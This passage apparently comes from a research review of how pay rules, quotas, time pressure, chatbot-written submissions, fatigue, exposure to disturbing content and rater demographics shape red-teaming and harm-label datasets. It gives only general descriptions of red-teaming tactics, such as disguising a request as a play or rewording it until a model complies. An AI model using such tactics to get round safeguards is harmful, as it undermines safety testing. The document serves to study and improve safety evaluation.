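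Experiments that vary quotas in red-teaming are hard to find, and there may be none, so their likely effects on attacks have to be inferred from incentives. A red-teamer who could lose her job for missing a target needs enough acceptable attacks by the end of the shift, so she would have reason to start with the ones she knows will pass. A rater under the same pressure would have reason to give difficult items whatever default answer the reviewer is least likely to question.

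### Seconds per item

Workers on a deadline gain more from a quick guess than from a careful answer that arrives too late. Time pressure probably leads raters to judge a long response by its opening and red-teamers to send something short and familiar. But fast work can be accurate when the task is simple and the system allows for mistakes.

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers a stream of images at a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. Workers missed some dogs and reacted late to others, as the researchers had told them to expect. The researchers shuffled the images differently for each person and used a statistical model to work out which image each keypress referred to. Five workers at this speed matched the 97% precision of three workers at their own pace, in a tenth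 of the total working time. Workers reported no measurable increase in mental effort. The method also worked for judging the sentiment of short texts.

Shuffling the images ensures that a late keypress lands on a different wrong image each time, so the mistakes cancel out, but it can't correct a shortcut that every rater takes. Krishna and colleagues also accepted missing some images of dogs as long as the ones they found were real, whereas the items missed in a safety dataset could be the most important.

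In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling with 674 workers and 6,337 tasks, the time a worker took had no significant relationship with quality, apart from clear outliers. Workers chose their own pace, though, so the quick ones may have been more skilled. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a manager told slow workers to hurry.

Better tools can speed up labelling without a deadline. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) had people label words that refer to race, religion, gender or sexuality in online comments. When software highlighted likely words in advance, the typical time per judgement fell from 82.5 to 45.5 seconds, and agreement, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.40 to 0.76. Some of that agreement may be due only to people accepting the same suggestions.

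Attack writers seem to benefit from time to experiment. In the Facebook chatbot study, Xu and colleagues found that workers provoked unsafe replies more successfully later in a session. They recommend conversations long enough for a worker to figure out what works against a particular model. A tight limit would cut this exploration short. But more time doesn't guarantee variety, because a worker who finds a strategy that works can repeat it for the rest of the session.

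### Paying for successful attacks

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost came close to paying red-teamers per success in *Beat the Machine*. They offered Mechanical Turk workers up to 50 cents for each web page that a hate speech or adult content classifier got wrong, plus one cent for every five pages submitted. They mainly wanted offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, but workers sent harmless pages that it wrongly flagged, because these were much easier to find. If one page in a thousand is hateful and the classifier is right 95% of the time, it will flag about 1,000 harmless pages for every hateful one it misses. Some workers also submitted random pages and insisted the classifier was wrong.

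The researchers then split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and paid more for mistakes the classifier had made with more confidence. Under these rules, 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages the researchers sampled across the classifier's range of confidence. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless. Pay per success can evidently uncover serious failures if the rule defines success well. But Attenberg and colleagues changed the rules one after another instead of assigning workers to them at random, so the size of each change's effect is unknown.

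*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) reports a randomised experiment in which some crowdworkers tried to write questions that fooled a model and earned an extra 15 cents for each success. Others wrote questions without a model or a bonus. Any difference between the two sets of questions could come from the bonus or from the task of trying to fool a model.

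### Choosing between two attacks

A simple calculation shows why pay per success favours repetition. Suppose a red-teamer earns $2 for each attack that works. She can adapt a familiar one, the request disguised as a play, in four minutes, and it works half the time. A novel attack takes her 15 minutes and works one time in five. If an attack takes *t* minutes, succeeds with probability *p* and pays *b* dollars per success, then

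$$\text{expected hourly earnings} = \frac{60}{t} \times p \times b$$

In an hour, the red-teamer can make 15 attempts with the familiar attack and expect 7.5 successes, or make four attempts with the novel one and expect 0.8. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare pay rules.

| Pay rule | Familiar attack, per hour | Novel attack, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per success | $15.00 | $1.60 |
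| $1 per attack submitted | $15.00 | $4.00 |
| $15 per hour | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $2 per repeated success, $20 for the first of its kind | $15.00 | $16.00 |

At $2 per success, she would earn more than nine times as much from the familiar attack as from the novel one, and the novel one would leave her with nothing in 41% of hours. Hourly pay removes the financial penalty for trying something new but gives her no reason to try it. If her employer adds a quota of 12 attacks an hour, meeting it with the familiar attack takes 48 minutes, and the remaining 12 minutes are too few for even one novel attempt.

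Once a novel attack works, the red-teamer can reuse it, so the time spent inventing it is partly an investment. She would need 75 minutes on average to find one, and could have earned $18.75 in that time with the familiar attack. The search is worthwhile only if the new attack works better or the familiar one is about to fail. Developers can make the familiar one fail by retraining the model between rounds of collection, which *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes as a way to encourage harder examples. If retraining cut the familiar attack's success rate to 5%, she would earn $1.50 an hour from it, slightly less than from the novel one.

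The last rule in the table pays directly for novelty, but someone has to decide what counts as new. A red-teamer could repeat a request, asking for a novel instead of a play, and claim the $20.

### Text borrowed from chatbots

Anyone paid per item can also save time by having a language model do the writing. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West concluded that crowdworkers were already using language models widely for writing tasks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 participants across several surveys and found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on the research platform Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

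*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) examines the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who agreed to share them. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but few used it for a large share of their work. Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions. They also paid for all 60 submissions that had a recorded decision and broke an explicit ban on AI, so workers saved time at almost no financial risk. People who volunteer their chat histories may have less to hide than those who don't, so the true amount of assistance could be higher.

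Text copied from chatbots makes a dataset less varied because many workers use the same chatbot. Suppose 100 red-teamers each contribute 1% of the attacks, and 40 of them paste in text from one chatbot. If the chatbot counts as a single author with a 40% share, the effective number of contributors falls from 100 to about 6. This is an extreme case, since people give chatbots different requests and edit the results. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones, and 14 of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very alike. A chatbot with safety training may also refuse to write the more serious attacks, which would leave the dataset with too many mild ones.

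Raters can use a language model to judge responses as well as to write text. If several of them paste the same responses into the same model, their labels will agree closely, and a developer could mistake one model's output for a human consensus.

Bans on AI use and technical obstacles to it have limited value. Xu and Malkin asked people not to use AI and disabled copying and pasting, which reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the answers. Someone who wants to finish quickly can still write a careless answer by hand.

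Open use of AI can improve adversarial writing. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), crowdworkers had a built-in AI assistant that suggested questions to fool another model. With some versions of the assistant, they spent more time per question written but less time per question that both fooled the model and passed a check. These workers had a bonus for success and a tool designed for the job, whereas a red-teamer who secretly uses a chatbot to meet a quota has an incentive to submit its first suggestion.

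## Studies of fatigue and exposure to disturbing material

Raters get tired even when they are well paid and have no deadline, and reading about violence or abuse all day may affect them in other ways too. "Fatigue" can cover at least six changes that would affect a dataset differently. A rater may be too tired to concentrate, or bored and no longer trying. Her standard can also *drift*, meaning that she gradually moves the line between harmful and harmless, perhaps without noticing. *Desensitisation* is a weaker reaction to disturbing material after repeated exposure. Some raters avoid painful topics, and some quit.

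The table gives the likely effects of each, predicted from how the two jobs work. Most of these predictions have not been tested on safety data.

| Change | Attacks | Harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Shorter and clumsier | More slips, or more use of a default answer |
| Boredom | More repetition, or odd experiments for fun | Long runs of the same answer |
| Drift | A changing idea of what counts as a success | Different labels for similar items early and late |
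| Desensitisation | More extreme, as milder attacks stop seeming harmful | Fewer items marked harmful |
| Avoidance | Gaps on the most painful topics | Skipped items, or labels given without reading to the end |
| Departure | Loss of experience and of some people's ideas | Labels closer to the views of those who stay |

These effects can hide each other. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are harmful. A rater misses five of them because she has become numb to that kind of material, and marks five harmless ones as harmful because fatigue has made her overcautious. She still reports 20 harmful responses, so a manager who tracks only that total won't notice the ten errors.

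The effect of desensitisation also depends on whether raters judge responses singly or in pairs. If everything seems milder by the same amount, raters will mark fewer single responses as harmful. But they will be just as likely to pick the less harmful of two responses, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference in perceived harm. Comparisons become less reliable if desensitisation also shrinks that difference. If a gap of 2.2 in perceived harm falls to 1.1, a rater will pick the less harmful response 75% of the time instead of 90%.

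### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three undergraduates through a labelling project of about ten weeks. The students labelled tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets and then labelled seven batches of about 500, while the software recorded the time of every label.

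Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Across the whole dataset it was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale and doesn't show the decline. The researchers used a version of kappa that treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, but the students rarely used two of them. If every batch had the same mix of labels as the finished dataset, a version that accounted for that mix would fall further, from about 0.90 to 0.48.

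The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the practice round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase for two of the three. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot", or labelling without much thought. But runs also get longer whenever one label becomes more common. For tweets in random order,

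$$\text{average run} = \frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of tweets that receive label *i*. A careful rater who found 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would have an average run of about 1.9. The longer runs could therefore mean that the students had stopped thinking, that they had become readier to answer "neutral", or that the later tweets were less varied.

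Speed did not explain the disagreements, since the students took about as long over tweets they agreed on as over tweets they disagreed on. They got faster, from a typical 20 seconds per tweet during practice to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Tweet length also made little difference. The students chose their own pace, as the video labellers did, so the speed result is weak evidence about deadlines.

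Agreement varied most with the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time share a context and have similar levels of energy. They recommend short deadlines for each batch, or online sessions in which everyone labels together.

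A less flattering explanation for the 0.98 is that the three students conferred while labeling. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, they could all label the same tweet within a minute only if they stayed within a few tweets of each other. They did this for 901 tweets, while for only 120 were their labels between a minute and an hour apart. Students who just happened to work on the same afternoon would not produce that pattern, so it looks as if they sat down together and kept in step. The software hid their labels from each other, and the researchers describe their work as independent, but the students could still have talked. If they did, that would raise agreement without making the labels any better.

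The time between the students' labels also varied with the order of the batches. They labelled each tweet less than a day apart on average in the first two batches, and more than 20 days apart in the last. The last batch's kappa of 0.60 is close to the 0.65 for all tweets labelled over a day apart. The longer gap could therefore account for most of the decline in agreement, or it could appear to matter only because something else lowered agreement in later batches. Comparing early and late tweets with the same gap would help to separate these explanations, and the researchers have released the timestamps needed to do it.

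The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in the fifth batch, when the students also had tests and assignment deadlines. Their fatigue may therefore have come from studying rather than labelling.

None of the students labelled the same tweet twice, so it is impossible to tell whether any student's standard changed. The material was also not especially disturbing. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is often unclear in political comments that criticise indirectly. The study is good evidence that agreement can decline sharply during a project without the decline showing in a single overall kappa, but it is weak evidence that fatigue was the cause.

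### Answering the same question twice

Researchers can detect drift more directly by giving a rater the same item again, but they seldom do, or seldom report it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found only 56 papers that measured raters' agreement with themselves, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language technology research.

In one experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. On offensive language, they each gave the same answer both times in 74.4% of cases on average, while two different raters agreed 68.3% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters may therefore have been inconsistency within each rater. An earlier study of hate speech over a similar period found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%.

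If each rater had a fixed opinion and slipped at random on a share *e* of answers, her two answers would match with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². A match rate of 74.4% corresponds to slips on about 15% of answers. By the earlier formula for random errors, slips at that rate would shrink a response's margin over 50% to about 70% of its true size, before adding any effect of tiredness or distress.

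Everyday labels are probably more stable than these, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about. But only 16 of the 30 people who began the first task finished everything, and if the less careful ones dropped out, the experiment overstates consistency. Raters were no less consistent on the offensive-language task than on the others, where self-agreement was 69.2% for sentiment and 80.5% for a grammatical task about what words refer to, so toxic content was not the main source of inconsistency. The researchers had also kept the offensive-language task short to limit exposure.

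Hidden repeats can also show the direction of a change. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether a rhetorical device in research papers was annoying. They saw the items in random order, with 80 repeated, and kept the same label for 61 and 67 of the repeats. One rater changed her mind about equally often in each direction. The other marked 5.6% of items from recent papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. Her rate was flat within each batch. Tiredness should build up during a batch, so this looks more like a change in her standard between sittings. The method would work just as well for harm labels.

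An individual rater's accuracy can also collapse within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) draws on records of people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, failing four of ten attention checks. Another improved at first, stayed accurate for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people as examples of drift, so the records can't be used to estimate how common such collapses are. A group's average accuracy can hide them, because it will barely move if one rater in ten collapses after 120 items.

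### Changes that only look like fatigue

Raters also change as they learn. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) describes people who sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets. The researchers used only each person's first 50 tweets because they saw possible signs of tiredness later. A vendor can't tell from speed alone whether a rater who gets faster has learned the task or stopped reading.

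Practice with feedback can outweigh any effect of tiredness on how consistently raters label. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), people who knew Myanmar's politics labelled 100 posts a day for hate speech over four days and discussed their disagreements. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93%. This is raw agreement, which is easy to achieve when few posts are hateful, and discussion may teach raters to make the same mistakes.

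Adding a new rater can cause a sudden drop in agreement, even when the other raters do not change. On a chart of agreement over time, this drop would look much like fatigue. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that three experienced raters all agreed on 62% of items in one round. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%.

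Later recruits may also differ from earlier ones. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in interviews, found that people who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, but could not explain why. These raters were new, so that project can't have worn them out.

Agreement between raters may also fall because the material changes. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), seven raters spent ten weeks labelling news-site comments for qualities such as compassion, reasoning and moral outrage. More toxic batches contained few examples of compassion or reasoning, and agreement on those labels fell as raters searched for any sign of them. If toxic batches lower agreement in this way, a researcher might blame the raters' distress for a drop caused by the change in the comments.

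### What exposure does to people

The best evidence that disturbing material harms workers comes from studies of content moderators, who decide which posts a social media platform should remove. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research. In one survey of 188 moderators, those who saw distressing content more often had more lasting distress. Other studies describe intrusive thoughts, nightmares, insomnia, depression and substance abuse. Gillespie and colleagues add that the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis includes repeated exposure at work in its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and that moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers.

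A survey taken at one moment can't prove that the content caused the distress. For example, distressed people may remember more of the disturbing material they saw. Such a survey can also understate the harm, because the moderators who suffered most may have left before it was taken.

Some moderators have reportedly adopted the fringe views in the posts they review. This would affect labels directly, since a moderator who comes to believe a conspiracy theory will probably stop marking it as harmful. Moderators also describe becoming emotionally desensitised as a way of coping. These accounts concern their feelings and don't show whether they also began to let more content through. A rater who no longer flinches at a threat may still recognise how serious it is, and may apply the written rules more steadily than a newcomer would.

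*Annotator in the Loop* surveyed and interviewed seven raters, who reported that toxic comments distressed them and reduced the hours they were willing to work. One sometimes dreaded the work, while another felt no major or lasting effect. They found batches with more positive comments easier to bear. The sample was very small, and news-site comments are milder than much of what red-teamers see. But the raters had flexible schedules, so distress could change who did the labelling even if nobody resigned.

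In the earlier example of the insult, 70 raters preferred the response containing it 80% of the time and the 30 who recognised it only 10%, or 59% overall. If the 30 find the work more upsetting and halve their hours, the figure becomes

$$\frac{70 \times 0.8 + 15 \times 0.1}{85} \approx 0.68$$

although nobody has changed their mind. The chance that two random judgements match also rises, from 52% to 56%. The developer would lose half the judgements of the people who understood the problem, and the agreement statistics would improve.

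### Measures to protect workers

Moderators protect themselves by shrinking images and muting videos, which they find much more upsetting with sound. Software can also blur images or remove their colour. A trial of such a tool has to measure accuracy as well as distress, because a moderator can recognise blood through a blur but may miss a small symbol or line of text that could make the image hateful. Overlooking such details would bias the moderator's labels towards "harmless".

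People who work with text are harder to protect, because a rater can't judge a sentence without reading it. The nearest equivalent is the preview that let Anthropic's reviewers skip conversations in 2022, but a skipped conversation gets no label. Pendse and colleagues point out that voice assistants create a new difficulty, because testers can't test them with the sound off.

Support from other people seems to help. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues about the work were less distressed, as were those whose employers offered mental health services. Moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed. The services may still have helped, since the people who seek help are probably those who need it most. Random assignment would settle the question, but this study only compared moderators who chose to use the services with those who didn't.

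Each measure could improve a dataset by keeping experienced people in the job, or damage it by hiding details and leaving gaps. Surveys of moderators' wellbeing can't show which effect is larger.

### Playing the attacker

Red-teamers have to prompt models for disturbing material as well as look at it. To test whether a model would help an extremist recruit followers, a red-teamer may study how extremists talk, write as one, and keep rewording the request until the model helps. She then records the model's output and starts again. Pendse and colleagues call this *interactional labour* and argue that it strains people in a way that reviewing does not, because the red-teamer helps to create the harmful material and has to act against her own values to do it.

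The argument starts from research on people who took part in violence. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and intrusive thoughts. One explanation is *moral injury*, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is deeply wrong.

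Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teaming can be stressful even though the red-teamer knows that she is typing to a machine, not hurting a person, and is doing it to make the machine safer. They point to an experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants knew that the character wasn't real, yet they showed physical signs of stress. Their stress rose above its starting level even when they communicated with her only through text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

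Red-teamers can also be compared to actors. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical students began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas or confused a character's thoughts with their own. Drama teachers therefore use "de-roling", a set of routines that help an actor leave the part behind, and Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could do the same.

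The comparison with actors is the most convincing of these, because actors also know that they are pretending. Veterans and slaughterhouse workers have actually killed, so their symptoms are weak evidence about someone who writes fiction for a chatbot. The Milgram experiment addresses the relevant objection, but it measured stress during a session, which is very different from lasting injury. Most red-teaming also resembles the text-only version, where the reaction was weaker. Some red-teamers have described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, so the concern does not rest on analogy alone. It is unknown how many have these symptoms, or whether they suffer more than people who only review the results. Gillespie and colleagues wrote that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

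If the argument is right, the effect on safety data could be serious. Pendse and colleagues cite research linking persistent, uncontrollable stress to lower creativity, and an observation that traumatised journalists may get stuck on a few aspects of a story. A red-teamer in the same state might keep returning to the same few attacks, much like a red-teamer on a piece rate. Pendse and colleagues describe this as a question that researchers could test. They also cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job, so the most skilled might be among the first to leave. Automation could add to the strain if models take over the routine attacks and leave people with the rare and disturbing ones.

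### Low distress and unused counselling

By contrast, Anthropic's 2022 survey of its reviewers found only weak negative feelings. Each averaged well below 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, including 0.24 each for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" and 0.16 for "hostile". Positive feelings were stronger, with 1.33 for "active" and 0.92 for "inspired". Paid work on harmful content evidently doesn't have to be miserable, at least for a small and well-supported group.

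But averages like these can hide a few bad experiences. The average for "upset" was 0.31 across 49 responses, a total of about 15 points. That could mean 15 responses of "1", or four or five responses of "3" or "4" with zeros from everyone else. Ganguli and colleagues sent the survey after every ten tasks (100 conversations), so anyone who stopped early because the work was upsetting might never have received it.

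The ratings also came from people who read others' attacks and had not played the attacker themselves, so their low score for shame is no evidence against the role-playing argument. The red-teamers who reportedly enjoyed the work had chosen their own topics and mostly wrote short attacks. Their situation was very different from that of someone whose employer assigns her to the topic of child abuse for six months.

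Organisers sometimes rely on even weaker evidence. Nobody used the therapists on call at the 2023 DEF CON event, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people can need help without asking for it. Stigma or insecure jobs may put them off, and performance targets may leave no time for an appointment. Workers under a non-disclosure agreement may not know what they are allowed to tell a therapist. Some content moderators feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer, and others didn't want to traumatise the counsellor with what they had seen.

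The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone at DEF CON was suffering. Counselling could have gone unused whether or not the event was harmful. The organisers could have investigated this by asking participants how they felt before the event, just after it and some weeks later, in a survey that no employer would see.

### From distress to labels

Research on moderators measures distress without checking whether it changes their decisions. Studies of labelling measure consistency, but mostly on material that isn't upsetting. *Annotator in the Loop* includes both reports of distress and weekly agreement scores, but the comments being labelled changed from batch to batch, so it can't show whether the two are related. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formal model assumes that distress pushes raters towards a shared shortcut, but doesn't test this.

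The case for protecting workers is strong, but the case that their distress has distorted any particular dataset is much weaker. Developers can protect workers without proof of distortion. Correcting for it, however, would require knowing its direction, and the predictions conflict. Desensitised raters should mark too little as harmful, while distressed raters who err on the side of caution should mark too much.

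An experiment could measure the short-term effect of disturbing material by randomly assigning raters to an hour of disturbing items or an hour of dull ones. Both groups would then label the same test items, including some they had labelled the day before. A change in the share marked harmful would reveal a shift in their standard, while changes to earlier labels in both directions would point to tiredness. Researchers would also have to count the raters who quit partway, since leaving them out could hide the largest effect.

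No ethics committee would approve deliberately exposing people to disturbing material for months. But vendors already assign some raters to such material for long periods, and labelling software records who labelled what and when. If vendors repeated a few items in every rater's work, they could compare the same rater's labels before and after a month on the worst material, without exposing anyone to more of it than the job already does.

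## Comparisons of red-teamers and raters from different groups

When two people label different conversations, a difference in their labels may come from the people or from the conversations. Researchers can separate these causes by having many people from known groups judge the same conversations. Most safety datasets have only three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a Google dataset for which 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, other people had tried to provoke Google's LaMDA chatbot on subjects such as race, politics and medicine. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters in each of three age groups. A second set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the US and India.

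In one of the 350 conversations, a user proposed looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so a majority vote would have given a different label in each group. Because the groups were so small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a difference, so it isn't typical of the 350.

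The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. They treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They checked the answers by hand before removing anyone, but a filter like this could still exclude people whose views are simply rare.

### Unsafe for any reason

Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, in five categories: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy on polarising topics and endorsements. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This is reasonable for a safety label, since accurate facts don't make up for a racist remark. But it also means that the share of unsafe verdicts depends on the length of the form. If a rater answers yes to question *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the answers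 are independent, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$$

With a 2% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each of 16 questions, a rater would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. In DICES, raters gave unsafe verdicts 33% of the time, for conversations where people were trying to cause trouble. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of mistakes, because a careless rater makes several at once. Still, a developer that adds questions to its form should expect more unsafe labels for the same conversations.

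The rule can also enlarge or hide differences between groups. Suppose one group marks each of five categories 5% of the time and another marks each 10% of the time, with each category marked independently. Their overall rates would be 23% and 41%, so a 5-point gap becomes an 18-point gap. If one group objected more often to bias and the other to misinformation, their overall rates could be identical. Two raters can also both mark a reply as unsafe but have unrelated reasons.

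The rule may partly explain a disagreement between people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 rate the same 350 conversations. It rated as safe 27 conversations that most people had called unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given a harmless reply to a request for medical, legal, financial or personal advice. The researchers interpret this as a difference in values. But GPT-4 gave one overall score, while people answered each question separately and so had more chances to object.

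Google's safety specialists were stricter than the crowd. They disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, mostly because they called a conversation unsafe when the crowd called it safe (30% of all conversations). Majority voting partly undoes the effect of the any-reason rule, because it labels a conversation safe even if 40% of raters call it unsafe. The specialists also write the guidelines for such evaluations, so their training may explain the disagreement as much as any difference in background.

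### Groups that agree with each other

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders. They divided agreement within each group by agreement between its members and outsiders, after correcting both for chance. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group shares a view. To see which ratios could be due to luck, they repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic details and recalculated the ratios.

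Neither age nor gender made a clear difference by itself in DICES. Latino raters were the only racial group with a ratio clearly above 1, at 1.14. Combining race and gender produced larger differences:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
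| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other mainly because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. Asian women agreed with raters outside their group more than with each other, so they had no shared view of safety that a vendor could represent by recruiting a few of them. Only the result for White men remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it is based on nine people.

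Homan and colleagues combined the two DICES sets and modelled each rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{baseline} + \text{rater} + \text{conversation} + \text{group} + \text{error}$$

The rater term measures how strict one person is across all conversations, and the conversation term measures how unsafe a conversation seems to raters in general. The group term measures how much of the remaining variation is explained by race, gender, age and education. Again, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but their combination did. East Asian women had roughly half the odds of White men of calling a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe.

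The largest differences were between rounds of data collection. The rounds had different raters, and some also differed in their conversations and in the number of safety questions, so the cause is unclear. A developer that compared raters from two projects could easily mistake a difference between the projects for a difference between the groups of raters.

### Small averages and changed verdicts

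In a larger study, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. These participants rated 1,000 images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The researchers favoured images on which earlier raters trained in safety policy had disagreed, so disagreement was likely.

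When people rated how harmful they personally found an image, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater, and 0.503 that one of the youngest raters gave a higher score than one of the oldest. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, 0.57 would mean that race accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in scores among Black and White raters.

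A small shift in scores can still change many verdicts, because developers usually turn scores into a yes or no. Under the same assumption, if 20% of White raters' scores exceeded a cut-off, 28% of Black raters' scores would exceed it.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters per image, comparing panels drawn from one ethnic group with panels drawn from outside it. Of 450 images chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that outsiders passed. White panels passed 17 that outsiders flagged. The researchers counted an image only if the panels disagreed in this way in at least half of 100 draws. But each ethnic group had supplied only about six ratings per image, so the draws reused the same few people. Some of these differences may therefore reflect which people happened to rate an image.

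The recruits also flagged many biased images that the policy-trained raters had passed. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because each recruit rated the harm to themselves and to others, and the researchers used the higher score. This favours "unsafe" much as the DICES rule does. The background of the policy-trained raters is unknown, so the rest of the gap could come from either their training or their background.

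The main evidence from many countries concerns offensive social media comments. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed D3, a dataset with ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Raters in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa agreed with each other more than with people elsewhere, by factors of 1.31, 1.22 and 1.36. Raters in the regions around India and China showed no such pattern. But all these levels of agreement were very low. North Americans scored 0.143 for agreement with each other and 0.110 for agreement with everyone else, so knowing one North American's answer would help little in predicting another's.

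Another comparison of offensiveness ratings within the US found modest differences. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens had 262 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and race, rate 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.3 points higher than White raters, and people in their early sixties scored them about 0.3 points higher than people under 25. Men and women did not differ clearly. The statistical model allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters, so it treated one strict person's 50 ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence. This makes the group differences look more certain than they are.

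Pei and Jurgens also found that White raters' average scores correlated more strongly with the dataset's original scores (0.66) than Black and Asian raters' did (about 0.4). They suggest that White people probably wrote the original labels, but White raters' averages would correlate better even if all groups had the same views. A comment with nine ratings from a representative sample would have several from White people and perhaps one from a Black person, and an average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating.

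### Politics and beliefs

Demographic groups partly stand in for beliefs and experiences that are harder to ask about. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers about their politics, personality and attitudes to women. The workers also judged whether tweets sent to seven public figures were sexist or misogynistic hate speech. The researchers compared the workers' labels with those of three team members, including a legal expert.

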